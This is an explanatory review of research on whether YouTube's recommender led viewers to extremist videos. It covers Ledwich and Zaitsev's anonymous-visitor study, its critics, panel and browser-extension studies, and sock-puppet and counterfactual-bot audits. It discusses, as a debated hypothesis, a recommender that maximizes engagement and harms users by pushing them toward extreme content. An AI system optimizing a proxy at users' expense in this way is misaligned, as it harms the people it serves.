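# Mark Ledwich's YouTube findings, later evidence, and the case that recommenders are misaligned AI

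## What did Ledwich claim about YouTube, and what could his data show?

A recommender is software that chooses which items to show a user. YouTube's fills the home page and the "Up Next" list beside the current video. Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019) that it accounts for more than 70 percent of the time people spend on the site. Since about 2018, journalists and researchers have argued over whether it leads ordinary viewers to watch extremist videos. Mark Ledwich, a software engineer in Australia, and Anna Zaitsev, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought it did not. In *Algorithmic Extremism* (2019), they reported that YouTube's recommendations led away from extremist channels and towards mainstream news.

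The dispute also matters to AI safety. In his book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell used recommenders that maximize engagement (clicks, watch time and other measured behaviour) as an example of AI with a badly specified objective already doing harm. The strength of that example depends partly on how YouTube's recommender affected its users.

### The rabbit-hole story

YouTube has changed its recommender's goal several times. Until 2012 it maximized views, and creators learned to attract clicks with exaggerated titles and salacious thumbnails. In March 2012 YouTube's engineers gave more weight to watch time. Later, researchers at Google Brain, an AI division of YouTube's parent company, rebuilt the system around neural networks and then added a method called Reinforce, which picks recommendations for their long-term effect on a person's viewing. Minmin Chen, one of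 those researchers, said in a talk that "we can really lead the users toward a different state". A YouTube spokesman told The New York Times that the purpose was accuracy, because the older system favored popular videos too much.

By 2019 YouTube's engineers had published descriptions of two sets of objectives for the recommender, engagement (such as clicks) and satisfaction (such as likes and the ratings people give to recommendations). So it is a simplification to say that the system Ledwich studied "maximizes engagement", though that seems closer to the truth for earlier years. Guillaume Chaslot, an engineer who worked on the recommender until Google fired him in 2013, told the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) that total watch time was the goal and that the company rejected his proposals for recommending quality (*The YouTube 'radicalization engine' debate continues*, 2020).

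Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist at the University of North Carolina, wrote the best-known version of the radicalization story. In *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer* (2018), she described watching videos of Donald Trump's rallies during the 2016 campaign to check some quotations. YouTube began to suggest and autoplay white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. When she created another account and watched videos of Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders, YouTube led her to left-wing conspiracy videos, some of which blamed the US government for the September 11 attacks. Videos about vegetarianism led to videos about veganism, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. She argued that Google earns more from advertisers the longer people stay, and that its software had apparently learned to keep them there by recommending increasingly extreme videos. In this "rabbit hole", recommendations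 lead viewers step by step to more extreme videos that they had not sought. Tufekci admitted that good data was hard to get. Her evidence was a handful of sessions, along with some tracking by Chaslot and others.

Roose told the story of one person, Caleb Cain, a college dropout in West Virginia who gave him a log of more than 12,000 videos and 2,500 searches. Roose reported that in late 2014 YouTube recommended Cain a self-help video by Stefan Molyneux, a Canadian talk-show host with far-right politics. The log goes back only to 2015, so this detail relies on Cain's memory. Two years later Cain was watching nearly 4,000 videos a year, and his media diet was mostly far-right channels. In 2018 left-wing creators began to appear in his recommendations, and their videos eventually persuaded him to abandon his far-right views. YouTube officials denied that recommendations generally steer people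 to more extreme videos. They told Roose that in internal tests people who watched one extreme video got, on average, more moderate suggestions afterwards, but they declined to share the data.

### How Ledwich and Zaitsev measured recommendations

Ledwich and Zaitsev assembled 816 channels so they could use numbers instead of anecdotes. Each channel had more than 10,000 subscribers or averaged over 10,000 views a month, and more than 30 percent of its content was on US politics, political news or cultural commentary. They started from published lists and earlier academic studies, then followed YouTube's own recommendations to add channels until they found no new ones. This last step makes channels that YouTube never recommends harder to find, a limitation they did not discuss.

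The two authors and a volunteer then labelled the channels, each watching more than 60 hours of video. They chose from 18 tags, such as "Libertarian", "Conspiracy" and "White Identitarian" (channels that promote the superiority of white people and Western civilization). They gave a channel a tag only when a majority agreed, with at most four tags per channel. Agreement was good for most tags but poor for a few, including "Provocateur" and "Revolutionary". The authors accepted that the labels were partly subjective. For instance, their examples of conspiracy theories included both the claim that Trump colluded with Russia and the claim that the moon landings were fake. For the analysis, they merged the tags into 13 groups, plus an "Unclassified" group for the remainder.

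Every day a program visited the channels' videos and recorded the recommendations. It did so as an anonymous visitor, with no account and no viewing history. From these lists the authors estimated impressions, an impression being one showing of a recommendation to a viewer, whether or not the viewer clicks. Only YouTube knows the true number. For any pair of videos A and B, their estimate was:

impressions from A to B = (recommendations from A to B ÷ all recommendations from A) × views of A × 10

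The 10 is the number of recommendations they counted per video. Adding up all the pairs gives the traffic between two groups, and subtracting one direction from the other gives the net flow.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a Fringe group gets 1,000 views a day, a News group gets 10,000, and each view shows 10 recommendations. If 30 percent of the recommendations on Fringe videos point to News, that makes 0.30 × 1,000 × 10 = 3,000 impressions a day. If 2 percent of the recommendations on News videos point to Fringe, that makes 0.02 × 10,000 × 10 = 2,000. The net flow is 1,000 impressions a day towards News. If views of News videos then double and the recommendations stay the same, impressions from News to Fringe rise to 4,000 while those from Fringe to News stay at 3,000, so the net flow becomes 1,000 a day towards Fringe.

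A net flow therefore mixes what the recommender suggests with how many people were already watching. If YouTube picked videos in proportion to their existing views, the flows between any two groups would cancel out. When Ledwich and Zaitsev called a group "disadvantaged", they meant in effect that it received fewer impressions than its popularity would predict. Popularity is a reasonable baseline for judging a recommender, but it differs from what people would watch with no recommender at all. The formula also multiplies the recommendation lists shown to an anonymous visitor by everyone's views, including those of logged-in people who saw different lists.

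### The four claims

The authors boiled the press coverage and earlier research down to four claims and gave a verdict on each.

| Claim | What it asserts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Radical bubbles | Recommendations get viewers of radical content to watch more of it than they otherwise would | Partially supported |
| Right-wing advantage | The recommender prefers right-wing content | Not supported |
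| Radicalization influence | The recommender exposes people to more extreme content than they would otherwise seek out | Not supported |
| Right-wing pathway | The recommender shows extreme right-wing content to viewers of mainstream and centre-left channels | Not supported |

The partial support for bubbles came mostly from mainstream channels. On centre-left mainstream channels such as CNN, 51 percent of recommendations stayed within the group, while 18.2 percent went to the Partisan Left group and 11 percent to the Partisan Right. On Conspiracy channels and White Identitarian channels such as Richard Spencer's, a very small share of recommendations went to channels in the same group.

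The result on right-wing advantage is less one-sided than the verdict suggests. Right-leaning channels as a whole lost impressions, but the Partisan Right group gained a net 16.9 million from other right-leaning groups and lost only 2.9 million to the Partisan Left. Fox News received more than half of the recommendations to the Partisan Right. Social justice and socialist channels also lost impressions. The division that best fits these results is between established media companies and independent YouTubers, with large outlets on both the left and right favored.

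Conspiracy channels received practically no recommendations, and White Identitarian channels almost none. Recommendations led to 5.5 million more impressions from conspiracy videos to the Partisan Right than the other way around. The White Identitarian group was also small, with 37 channels and about a third of the views of a similar number of libertarian channels. Molyneux's channel was one of those 37, so an anonymous visitor in 2019 would hardly ever have seen the kind of recommendation that Cain remembered from 2014.

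The authors concluded that YouTube's recommender "actively discourages" viewers from visiting extremist content, and that the people who create and consume such content are responsible for it.

### Data without users

Critics objected within days. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan had spent a year studying YouTube radicalization with his students, according to Tubefilter (2019). He argued that the study's design rested on a false premise, because recommenders are powerful when they adapt to a person and the data did not follow any actual users. Roose added, as Quartz reported, that outsiders had no access to the personal paths they would need to study. Tufekci laughed at the idea of studying recommendations while logged out.

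Sancho McCann made the same objection more patiently. In *A critique of "Algorithmic Extremism"* he called the data a valuable contribution, then rewrote the abstract so that each conclusion covered only new users without a viewing history. Ledwich and Zaitsev had written that they did not expect a "drastic difference" between anonymous and logged-in recommendations, citing a paper by YouTube's engineers. McCann found that this paper describes recommendations that take account of a user's watch history, demographics, time and location. Ledwich and Zaitsev's own limitations section also gives them little support. They reported noticing, anecdotally, that recommendations become more finely tuned with each video watched, though a personal account they looked at was still sent towards mainstream channels.

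Among other replies, Ledwich told CJR that much of the research behind the radicalization theory also used anonymous data, since personalized data is so hard to get. This is a fair complaint about double standards. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content*, a 2021 journal article, lists missing personalization as a limitation of both his study and its best-known rival, by Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues. But the complaint doesn't support his conclusion, because if anonymous data can't show that YouTube radicalizes people, it can't show that YouTube deradicalizes them either.

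He also argued that personalized recommendations should average out to something similar. They might, but the radicalization story wasn't about the average viewer. If one viewer in a hundred were recommended only white identitarian videos and the other 99 were recommended none, the average would be 1 percent, which is hard to tell apart from the "almost none" that he and Zaitsev found.

In a reply to Narayanan, Ledwich and his co-author also cited some real-world corroboration from conspiracy theorists, who were complaining that YouTube now funnelled traffic to Fox News. These complaints are stronger evidence than they sound, because a channel's traffic includes logged-in viewers. But they came from interested parties, and the amount of traffic a channel received doesn't show who its remaining viewers were or how they got there. Ledwich later worked on personalized recommendations.

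The paper accurately describes the recommendations YouTube showed in 2019 to a visitor with no history. They favoured large media outlets over independent creators and almost entirely left out conspiracy and white identitarian channels. Tubefilter went too far in calling the recommender incapable of leading an anonymous visitor to more radical videos. Even anonymous recommendations depend on the video being watched, and if they had led everyone towards more extreme videos, this study could have detected it. The result therefore counts against the broadest form of Tufekci's story, at least for 2019, because her second account was new, with little history. It is very weak evidence about someone like Cain, whose log held thousands of videos.

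The data don't support the paper's verdicts on influence. Testing whether people watched something "more than they would otherwise" requires comparing what they watched with what they would have watched without the recommendations, and the authors observed neither. Their data leave the claims about radicalization influence and radical bubbles unresolved. The verdict on the right-wing pathway has slightly more support, because part of that claim is about what YouTube shows to people on mainstream channels, but the data cover only visitors without a history. The authors were also mistaken to combine their anonymous lists with YouTube's statement that recommendations produce 70 percent of views and infer that most views go to left-leaning mainstream content. The 70 percent covers everyone's viewing, much of it personalized.

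### The 2019 change and Ledwich's three phases

The study's timing also limits what it can show. In January 2019 YouTube changed its recommender to reduce the spread of "borderline content", its term for videos that come close to breaking its rules. In June it announced that it would nudge people who had watched a series of conspiracy videos towards more authoritative news sources. The company later reported that users interacted with 70 percent less borderline content, though, as CJR noted, it gave no exact numbers and did not define the category. Ledwich and Zaitsev described the recommender in its "current state", after at least the first of these changes, and published no comparison with the period before. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026), a recent study of extremism on the platform, describes their findings as suggesting a decline in rabbit-hole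 effects. There may well have been a decline, but their single measurement can't show it.

The question of timing came up again a year later, when Robert Wiblin interviewed Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist and prominent critic of social media, for the 80,000 Hours podcast. In *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media companies* (2020), Harris repeated the objection about anonymous data. But he conceded that YouTube was radicalizing people "much, much less now than it did two years ago", and credited critics like himself for the improvement. As evidence about the earlier period, he said YouTube had recommended videos by the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones 15 billion times, more than the combined traffic of Fox News, the Guardian, the BBC and The New York Times. Wiblin asked how many recommendations YouTube had made in total, and Harris had no figure.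 The comparison with traffic is also uneven, since traffic counts people who visited a site, while most people may scroll past a recommendation.

After his paper came up in that interview, Ledwich wrote a response that divided the recommender's history into three phases: clickbait, view-neutral and authoritative. He conceded that press criticism had helped cause the 2019 change, which began the authoritative phase. The clickbait phase matches Roose's report that YouTube rewarded clicks before 2012. "View-neutral" most naturally means recommending videos roughly in line with their popularity, which would make the paper's net flows zero.

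This account is more careful than the 2019 paper. It also limits what the paper can refute, because Tufekci's rally videos and most of Cain's log date from the middle phase, for which the paper has no flow data. Ledwich still thought Harris had the facts wrong. Posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as mark_ledwich, he considered the possibility that YouTube radicalized more people than a site without recommendations would, because some users clicked on radical videos whenever they appeared. He argued that even this should be called demand.

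## Do people reach extreme videos through recommendations or because they look for them?

Kevin Munger and Joseph Phillips, political scientists at Pennsylvania State University, worked out the demand explanation in more detail than Ledwich did. In an early draft they called the opposing view the "Zombie Bite" theory, in which the recommender infects moderate viewers with far-right videos. Munger and Phillips (2022), in *Right-Wing YouTube*, argued that much of the far right's audience could have existed before the videos did. Job losses, isolation and distrust of established institutions had left many people, especially young men, with grievances and spare time, but few broadcasters shared their views. YouTube changed the supply, because one person with a webcam can make an hour of video in an hour, and fans can pay creators directly through livestream donations or monthly pledges on sites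 such as Patreon. In their account, the recommender matches videos to people's tastes and helps them find fringe channels, but it doesn't create those tastes.

Munger and Phillips also counted views, and found that viewing of the extreme right had been falling since mid-2017, well before YouTube changed its recommender in January 2019. Manoel Horta Ribeiro, a computer scientist then at the Swiss university EPFL, read the draft and suggested that the apparent fall might come from missing videos (*Comments on "A Supply and Demand Framework for YouTube Politics"*, 2019). YouTube had banned several of the largest white nationalist channels, including the first, third and fifth most viewed, and some of their videos had moved to other sites.

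Ledwich claimed that people who want conspiracy content will find it somewhere online. In the discussion under his Effective Altruism Forum post, he added that he suspected violent radicalization was caused mainly by disillusionment, experience of malevolence and grooming by violent groups, rather than by algorithms. He cited no evidence for this suspicion.

### Commenters who moved to the alt-right

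The best evidence against demand as the only explanation came from comments on YouTube videos. For *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues collected more than 72 million comments from 349 channels. They sorted the political channels into three communities. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consists of academics and podcasters, such as Jordan Peterson, who discuss controversial subjects like race and IQ without necessarily endorsing extreme views. The "alt-lite" flirts with white supremacist ideas but denies embracing them, and the "alt-right" openly promotes them. They used 68 large media channels for comparison.

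The researchers then picked people who had never commented on an alt-right video and tracked their later comments. Some of these people had commented only on videos from the two milder communities in 2017. Among those the researchers could still follow in 2018, about 12 percent, or more than 60,000 people, had by then commented on an alt-right video. At most about 5 percent of the people who started on the media channels had done so. Roughly 40 percent of the people commenting on alt-right videos in 2018 had earlier commented only on videos from the milder communities.

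Ledwich objected that the study measured movement in only one direction. If as many people leave the alt-right as join it, the group isn't growing. He was right about the design, because everyone in the tracked groups started with no alt-right comments, so their count could only go up. The comparison with the media group helps somewhat, because its members also started with none and far fewer of them moved. But it doesn't show whether the alt-right gained more people than it lost.

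Munger and Phillips's theory seems able to explain some of this migration, although Horta Ribeiro argued in his reply to them that it could not. If people with far-right views had few far-right videos to watch, they would have watched milder channels and moved once more far-right videos appeared. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues themselves found that alt-right channels published little before 2016. The theory is less able to explain the people who started on milder channels in 2017, when the alt-right was already active.

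Neither reading shows what the recommender did. The researchers also simulated a visitor who started on an alt-lite channel and followed five recommendations. The visitor reached an alt-right channel about once in 25 attempts through YouTube's channel recommendations, and about once in 2,000 through its video recommendations. These were anonymous recommendations from 2019, with the same weaknesses as Ledwich's. The researchers wrote that their work gives "little insight on why" the pathways exist, and Horta Ribeiro later agreed that it had not shown a noteworthy effect of the algorithm.

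### What 300,000 Americans watched, 2016 to 2019

Ledwich said the best study he had seen used the real web browsing of a representative sample, and that its researchers were redoing their analysis with better classifications. His description fits *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020; final version 2021). It is a panel study, which follows a recruited group of people over time. The market research company Nielsen logged the desktop browsing, on YouTube and other websites, of 309,813 Americans who visited YouTube at least once between January 2016 and December 2019. The researchers labelled 974 political channels, borrowing most of their categories from Ledwich and Zaitsev and from Horta Ribeiro's team.

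Far-right viewing was rare. In a typical month, about 0.05 percent of the panel belonged to the far-right "community", meaning people whose political viewing on YouTube was mostly far-right. That share peaked at the end of 2016 and then fell slightly. But the far-right share of all YouTube watch time rose from 0.17 percent in 2016 to 0.30 percent in 2019, so a stable group was watching more. Channels the authors called "anti-woke", which define themselves mainly by opposition to progressive movements on race and gender, grew faster, from 0.31 to 1.02 percent of watch time. Although the far-right share was small, the authors estimated that about 335,000 Americans watched something from a far-right channel in an average month.

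The first version of the study, *Evaluating the scale, growth, and origins of right-wing echo chambers on YouTube* (2020), reported a "small but growing" echo chamber of far-right viewing. The final version describes the far-right audience as small and stable, and most of the growth appears under the anti-woke label. Some of the change may therefore come from how the authors sorted the channels. Neither version found evidence that recommendations were the cause.

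Hosseinmardi and colleagues also measured movement in both directions, which Ledwich had found missing. From one month to the next, about 6 percent of the far-right community moved to the anti-woke community, while 2 percent of the anti-woke community moved to the far right. They concluded that the evidence did not support the idea that anti-woke channels are a gateway. But these percentages are shares of each community, and the anti-woke community ended up much larger. If it were three times the size, the same number of people would move each way. The figures do show that many people leave the far right, which a study that counted only movement toward it would miss.

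To test the recommender's role, the authors looked at the page each person had open just before a video. For far-right videos, 41 percent of these pages were on other websites, 36 percent were other YouTube videos, 8 percent were the YouTube home page, 7 percent were channel pages and 6 percent were searches. The authors stressed that people were roughly twice as likely to arrive from somewhere other than a YouTube video. But the recommender also fills the home page, so about 44 percent of views could have followed a recommendation. The true share could be higher, because the method can miss videos that autoplay in a background tab, or lower, because people can move between videos without a recommendation. A more informative comparison is with mainstream left-leaning channels, where 40 percent of views came from another YouTube video. The far right therefore did not depend unusually heavily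 on this route.

They also checked whether viewing became more extreme within a session. In sessions of 20 or more videos, far-right videos were spread almost evenly, with slightly more near the beginning. Longer sessions had a smaller proportion of far-right videos. This is good evidence against the rabbit hole Tufekci described, which pulls people in during an evening. It is weaker evidence against slow change, since a personalized recommender can learn from months of viewing, and Cain's change took years.

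Finally, members of the far-right community were about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right websites. They may have already been interested in such material and looked for it on YouTube and elsewhere, or some of them may have become interested through YouTube and then looked for it on other sites. The study doesn't show whether the interest or the YouTube viewing came first.

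Three of the four years of data come from before the 2019 change, so YouTube's reforms are a weaker explanation for these results than for Ledwich's. The main gap is that the researchers could see what people watched but not what YouTube had recommended to them. The data also excluded viewing on phones, and the researchers warned that their findings are weak evidence about the radicalization of individuals or small groups.

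### Who watched extremist channels in 2020

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) supplied the missing evidence on recommendations, but only for the period after the change. 1,181 Americans installed a browser extension that recorded the videos they watched and the recommendations shown beside them. It ran from July to December 2020, for a median of 133 days per person. The researchers recruited extra people who used YouTube heavily or had expressed racial or gender resentment, then weighted the results to resemble the US adult population.

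The researchers used two lists of mostly right-wing channels, both compiled from earlier research. The 322 "alternative" channels present discredited views as unfairly marginalized. The category is broad, and Joe Rogan's podcast alone accounted for more than a fifth of the time people spent watching it. The 290 "extremist" channels included those of Stefan Molyneux and the former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke.

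During the study, 15 percent of participants watched at least one video from an alternative channel, and 6 percent watched at least one from an extremist channel. Just 0.6 percent of participants, about seven people, accounted for 80 percent of the viewing time on extremist channels. On alternative channels, 1.7 percent of participants accounted for the same share.

An earlier browser study, apparently the same team's report for the Anti-Defamation League, had higher figures of 22.1 and 9.2 percent. Muhsin Yesilada and Stephan Lewandowsky cite it in their *Systematic review* (2022) of research on YouTube's recommendations. Six of the seven studies on extremist content in that review implicated the recommender. A recommender can keep serving extremist videos to people who already watch them without drawing in many new viewers, so these findings conflict less than they seem to.

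That is roughly what Chen and colleagues found. When someone was watching an extremist video, 41 percent of the recommendations beside it were for other extremist videos. Ledwich and Zaitsev had found hardly any such recommendations for their white identitarian channels. The two studies used different channel lists and dates, so comparing them isn't a clean test of personalization, but the comparison gives little support to Ledwich and Zaitsev's expectation that logged-in recommendations would look much the same. Chen and colleagues also found that recommendations for extremist videos were very rare when people were watching mainstream news or non-political videos.

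Most of the viewing came from subscribers. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel were about half of those who watched any extremist video, but they accounted for 85 percent of the views. For alternative channels, subscribers accounted for 93 percent of the views. About half of the views of extremist and of alternative videos came directly after a page outside YouTube, compared with 42 percent for mainstream news. Viewers had visited a fringe social network such as Gab or 4chan just before 9 percent of extremist views.

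Many participants had answered questions about race and gender in a 2018 survey, and their answers also predicted viewing. In the authors' model, a person with the lowest score for hostile sexism would watch less than half a minute of alternative videos a week, and a person with the highest score more than six hours. The exact size of that gap is doubtful because there were so few heavy viewers. Racial resentment also predicted viewing, but only when the model left out hostile sexism. The two were so closely correlated that they are hard to separate.

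The authors then counted rabbit holes, applying four conditions one after another.

| Condition | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The video came from a more extreme type of channel than the one before | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
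| The person subscribed to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Only 1 percent of participants met all four conditions and ended up on an extremist video. The definition is generous in that a single step is enough, so someone who went from a cooking video to a recommended Joe Rogan episode would count. But it excludes anything a person watches after subscribing, even if they first followed a recommendation and went on to watch hundreds of similar videos. The authors called their figures a lower bound and pointed out that a very low rate could still affect many people across YouTube's whole audience. Three percent of American adults would be several million people in less than six months, though most would have seen only videos from the broad alternative list.

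### Where the demand came from

The two panel studies make it hard to believe that YouTube was turning large numbers of ordinary viewers into extremists in these years. They provide less evidence about the people the argument is about, the few who watched most of the extremist videos.

A subscription shows what someone wants now, but not how they first found the channel. If Cain had joined the 2020 study during his far-right years, his subscriptions would have made it look as if he had clearly sought out extreme videos, even though he remembered starting with a recommendation. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) similarly points out that Chen and colleagues' results don't rule out that recommendations first exposed these viewers to the channels. The 2018 survey doesn't rule this out either, because participants could have been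 using YouTube for years by then. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that YouTube's recommendations might have increased participants' resentment. They also suggested that susceptible people might already have been radicalized before 2019, leaving fewer new cases to find in 2020.

In *Susan Wojcicki Wants You To Think That YouTube's Algorithm is All-Powerful*, Munger noted that Molyneux was popular at the time, and doubted that any way of making recommendations, by software or by people, would have kept Cain from ever seeing one of his videos. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that one recommendation changed Cain's life. It is less convincing about the thousands of videos Cain watched afterwards, because a different recommender might have offered him more videos of other kinds.

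Part of the disagreement is about what counts as demand. Ledwich would call it demand if someone clicks on a radical video whenever one appears. But if that person would never have searched for the video, they watched it partly because it was recommended. Ledwich also claims that people who want such videos would find them elsewhere. If that were true of most viewers, it would settle the disagreement in his favour. The overlap between far-right viewing on YouTube and far-right browsing elsewhere is consistent with his claim, but shows only that people used both. Neither panel study removed recommendations to see what people would do without them, though a later study approximated this with automated accounts.

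### Extremism without the algorithm

Becca Lewis, then a doctoral student at Stanford, thought both sides paid too much attention to the recommender. In *All YouTube, Not Just the Algorithm, is a Far-Right Propaganda Machine*, she argued that the problem was YouTube as a whole. CJR reported that she believed YouTube could remove its recommender and still be one of the largest sources of far-right propaganda online, because of the celebrity culture and communities around its creators.

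Lewis's earlier research had mapped a network of political YouTubers who appeared on one another's shows. Rogan, for instance, interviewed the anti-feminist YouTuber Carl Benjamin, who debated the white supremacist Richard Spencer. A fan of Rogan could reach Spencer by following people they liked, without a recommendation and without having wanted white supremacist videos at the start. This would be a problem for both Ledwich and his critics, because neither the algorithm nor existing demand alone would explain it. The high share of views from subscribers fits Lewis's argument. The movement between communities that Hosseinmardi and colleagues measured supports it less, although a person can watch a guest once without changing communities.

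*The YouTube Apparatus* (Munger, 2024) describes radicalization as a feedback loop in which creators and audiences radicalize each other, with creators learning what works from likes, views and comments. If so, YouTube partly creates the demand for extreme videos, even if its recommendations never change anyone's mind.

*Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* examined whether YouTube's creators lead their viewers or follow them. The researchers surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later, asking how willing they were to support groups that broke the law or used violence for causes they believed in. They then compared the YouTube histories of 52 people who had become markedly more extreme with those of 286 whose views had stayed about the same. The videos the first group watched contained 7 percent more angry language and 13 percent more language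 about grievances.

The researchers then compared two daily series for the first group: the language of new videos from the channels it favoured and the language of the videos its members watched. They used a Granger test, which checks whether the past of one series improves predictions of the other beyond what the other's own past provides. Angry language, language about power and language about out-groups in new videos each helped predict the same kind of language in the videos watched. Viewing helped predict the language of new videos only for anger. The researchers concluded that production mostly shapes consumption, with a feedback loop for anger.

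If this is right, creators do more than serve tastes that people already have. But the evidence is weak. The favoured channels included CNN, MSNBC and Fox. A war or a political crisis will make both broadcasts and viewing angrier, and the broadcasters often react first. Fifty-two viewers could hardly influence CNN, so they have to stand in for a much larger audience. The authors also ran 24 tests and reported the time lag that gave the strongest result in each, which makes chance findings more likely. They had no record of recommendations, so they couldn't tell whether the angrier videos reached people through subscriptions, links from other sites or the recommender.

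## What does the recommender do once viewers' own choices are separated out?

One commenter on Ledwich's forum post thought that Ledwich and his critics could both be right. YouTube might recommend radical videos less often than an unbiased system would, yet still radicalize more people than a system that never recommended them. Ledwich replied that he would call such an effect "demand".

The two used different baselines, and the choice of baseline can reverse the answer. In an invented example, far-right videos get 2 percent of a site's views and 1 percent of its recommendations. The recommender disadvantages them relative to their popularity. It may still increase far-right viewing compared with a site that has no recommendations, because some people click on videos they would never have searched for. If 50 percent of the videos one viewer watches are far-right, but only 20 percent of that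 viewer's personalized recommendations are, the recommender looks moderating compared with the viewer's own choices. All three statements can be true at once. Ledwich and Zaitsev used popularity as the baseline, while claims about radicalization mostly require a comparison with a site that has no recommendations, which is harder to observe.

Ledwich told the commenter that measuring the real influence of recommendations would take experiments, which only YouTube could run unless it let a third party supply the recommendations. Outside researchers have since found partial substitutes, either running automated viewers on the real site or building an imitation of YouTube whose recommendations they could change.

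### Automated viewers with a political diet

In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues used 100,000 sock puppets. These are automated viewers that watch chosen videos so researchers can record what YouTube then recommends.

To give each video a political position, the researchers looked at who had shared it on Twitter. They counted how many well-known left-wing figures (L) and right-wing figures (R) those people followed, and calculated:

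slant = (R − L) ÷ (R + L)

The result runs from −1 to +1, and they divided that scale into five equal ranges from "very left" to "very right". Each sock puppet watched 100 random videos from one range, for 30 seconds each. The sock puppets weren't signed in to Google accounts, but YouTube can also personalize recommendations through cookies.

The researchers then opened YouTube's home page, where a visitor typically sees eight recommendations before scrolling.

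| Home page recommendations | Very-left sock puppets | Very-right sock puppets |
|---|---|---|
| First one from the same range | 58.0% | 65.5% |
| First one from the same side, including milder videos | 77% | 81.7% |
| First one from the opposite side | 16.2% | 8.3% |
| All eight: share from the same side | 57.2% | 68.7% |
| All eight: share from the opposite side | 23.0% | 14.3% |

So the recommendations followed the sock puppets' politics, more closely on the right, without shutting out the other side. They also leaned right in a way that the sock puppets' training doesn't explain. For sock puppets that had watched only centrist videos, 44 percent of first recommendations were right or very right, and 30 percent were centrist. The researchers showed another small group equal amounts of very-left and very-right video, and its home pages leaned heavily right.

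Next, each sock puppet started from one of its training videos and followed the "Up Next" recommendation for 20 steps. On the very-right trails, the share of very-right recommendations was 1.7 times its starting level after one step, but only about 1.37 times after twenty. A rabbit hole should produce a steady climb, and this looks more like a jump followed by a partial decline. The very-left trails showed no lasting increase. Among videos that matched the sock puppet's politics, the average slant changed by a statistically significant but tiny amount, from +0.77 to +0.79 on the very right and from −0.75 to −0.79 on the very left.

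But slant is a poor measure of extremism. It reflects the politics of the people who share a video, so a partisan cable news segment and a white nationalist's monologue could get the same score. The researchers therefore also used lists of 4,150 "problematic" channels, compiled partly from labels by Ledwich and Zaitsev and by Horta Ribeiro's team. The lists are broad, and include socialists, religious conservatives and the Intellectual Dark Web as well as QAnon and white identitarian channels.

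Problematic channels supplied 1.2 percent of the recommendations at the first step and 2.5 percent at the tenth. Tufekci's story predicts such a rise. The share doubled, but the increase was 1.3 percentage points, or about one more such video in every 77 recommendations. The share fell somewhat after the tenth step, possibly because the lists cover fewer of the obscure channels found deeper in the trail.

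Haroon and colleagues stressed that 36.1 percent of the sock puppets received at least one problematic recommendation. The share was 40 percent on the very right and 32 percent on the left and in the centre. These figures are much higher than 2.5 percent because each trail contained about 80 recommendations, so even a rare kind of video will often turn up once. It is more troubling that YouTube suggested problematic channels to sock puppets that had never watched them, including centrist ones. None of the training videos came from those channels.

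A sock puppet that always follows the next recommendation can't show how often a person would do the same. People might ignore the one problematic video in a list or pick it every time. The sock puppet also can't show what a similar person would have watched without following recommendations. In *New Study Suggests Right-Wing Bias in YouTube Recommendation Algorithm* (Iyer, 2023), Horta Ribeiro praised the audit's quality and scale but urged extreme care in reporting it, because it used neither real viewing histories nor viewers who make choices. He also co-authored a study, published two months later, that was designed to address both problems.

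Ledwich also turned to trained sock puppets, in *Radical bubbles on YouTube?*, a 2022 paper with Zaitsev and A. Laukemper. As Haroon and colleagues summarize it, the study found moderate filter bubbles, meaning that recommendations resembled what a viewer had already watched, and more personalization on the home page than in Up Next. Ledwich and Zaitsev had thus begun to measure the effect of personalization, which in 2019 they had only assumed would not make a "drastic difference." It is debatable whether a moderate bubble amounts to one.

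### Replaying real viewers' histories

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024), the study Horta Ribeiro worked on, came largely from the team behind the Nielsen panel study. The researchers started with new Nielsen data on the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. They took stretches of 120 consecutive videos from heavier YouTube users. They scored each channel's partisanship using data on which Reddit communities share similar content. The scores had an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.08, and "far right" meant more than two standard deviations to the right of the average.

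They chose 125 of these histories, 32 of them centrist and 93 with substantial far-right viewing. For each one, four bots with their own Google accounts watched the person's first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. After that, one bot, the control, watched the next 60 videos the person had watched. Another always chose the top video in the sidebar, the list beside the current video. The other two chose at random, one from the top 30 sidebar recommendations and one from the top 15 on the home page. The team repeated this up to three times per history because YouTube doesn't give identical recommendations to identical accounts.

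The researchers defined a viewer's preference as a gap:

preference = partisanship of the control bot's videos − partisanship of the recommendation-following bot's videos

A positive number means the person's own path was further right than the recommender's. Before adjusting for what the person had watched, the gap in the study's statistical model started at 0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for random sidebar videos and 0.047 for the home page. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by about 0.003 for the sidebar bots and 0.002 for the home page bot. Thirty more such videos would widen the sidebar gap by about 0.09, more than half the distance from an average video to the far-right cut-off. For centrist viewers, the bots differed little.

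The gap stayed the same over 60 consecutive recommendations, so following them produced no drift towards the extremes. The earlier panel study had found that watching several far-right videos close together predicts more far-right viewing afterwards. Here, after such bursts, the control bots went on to watch more far-right videos, but the bots following recommendations did not increase their viewing as much. This suggests that a burst reflects a change in the person's interests, not an overreaction by the recommender. Results were similar for far-left viewers. They were also similar when the most far-right accounts subscribed to their three most visited channels.

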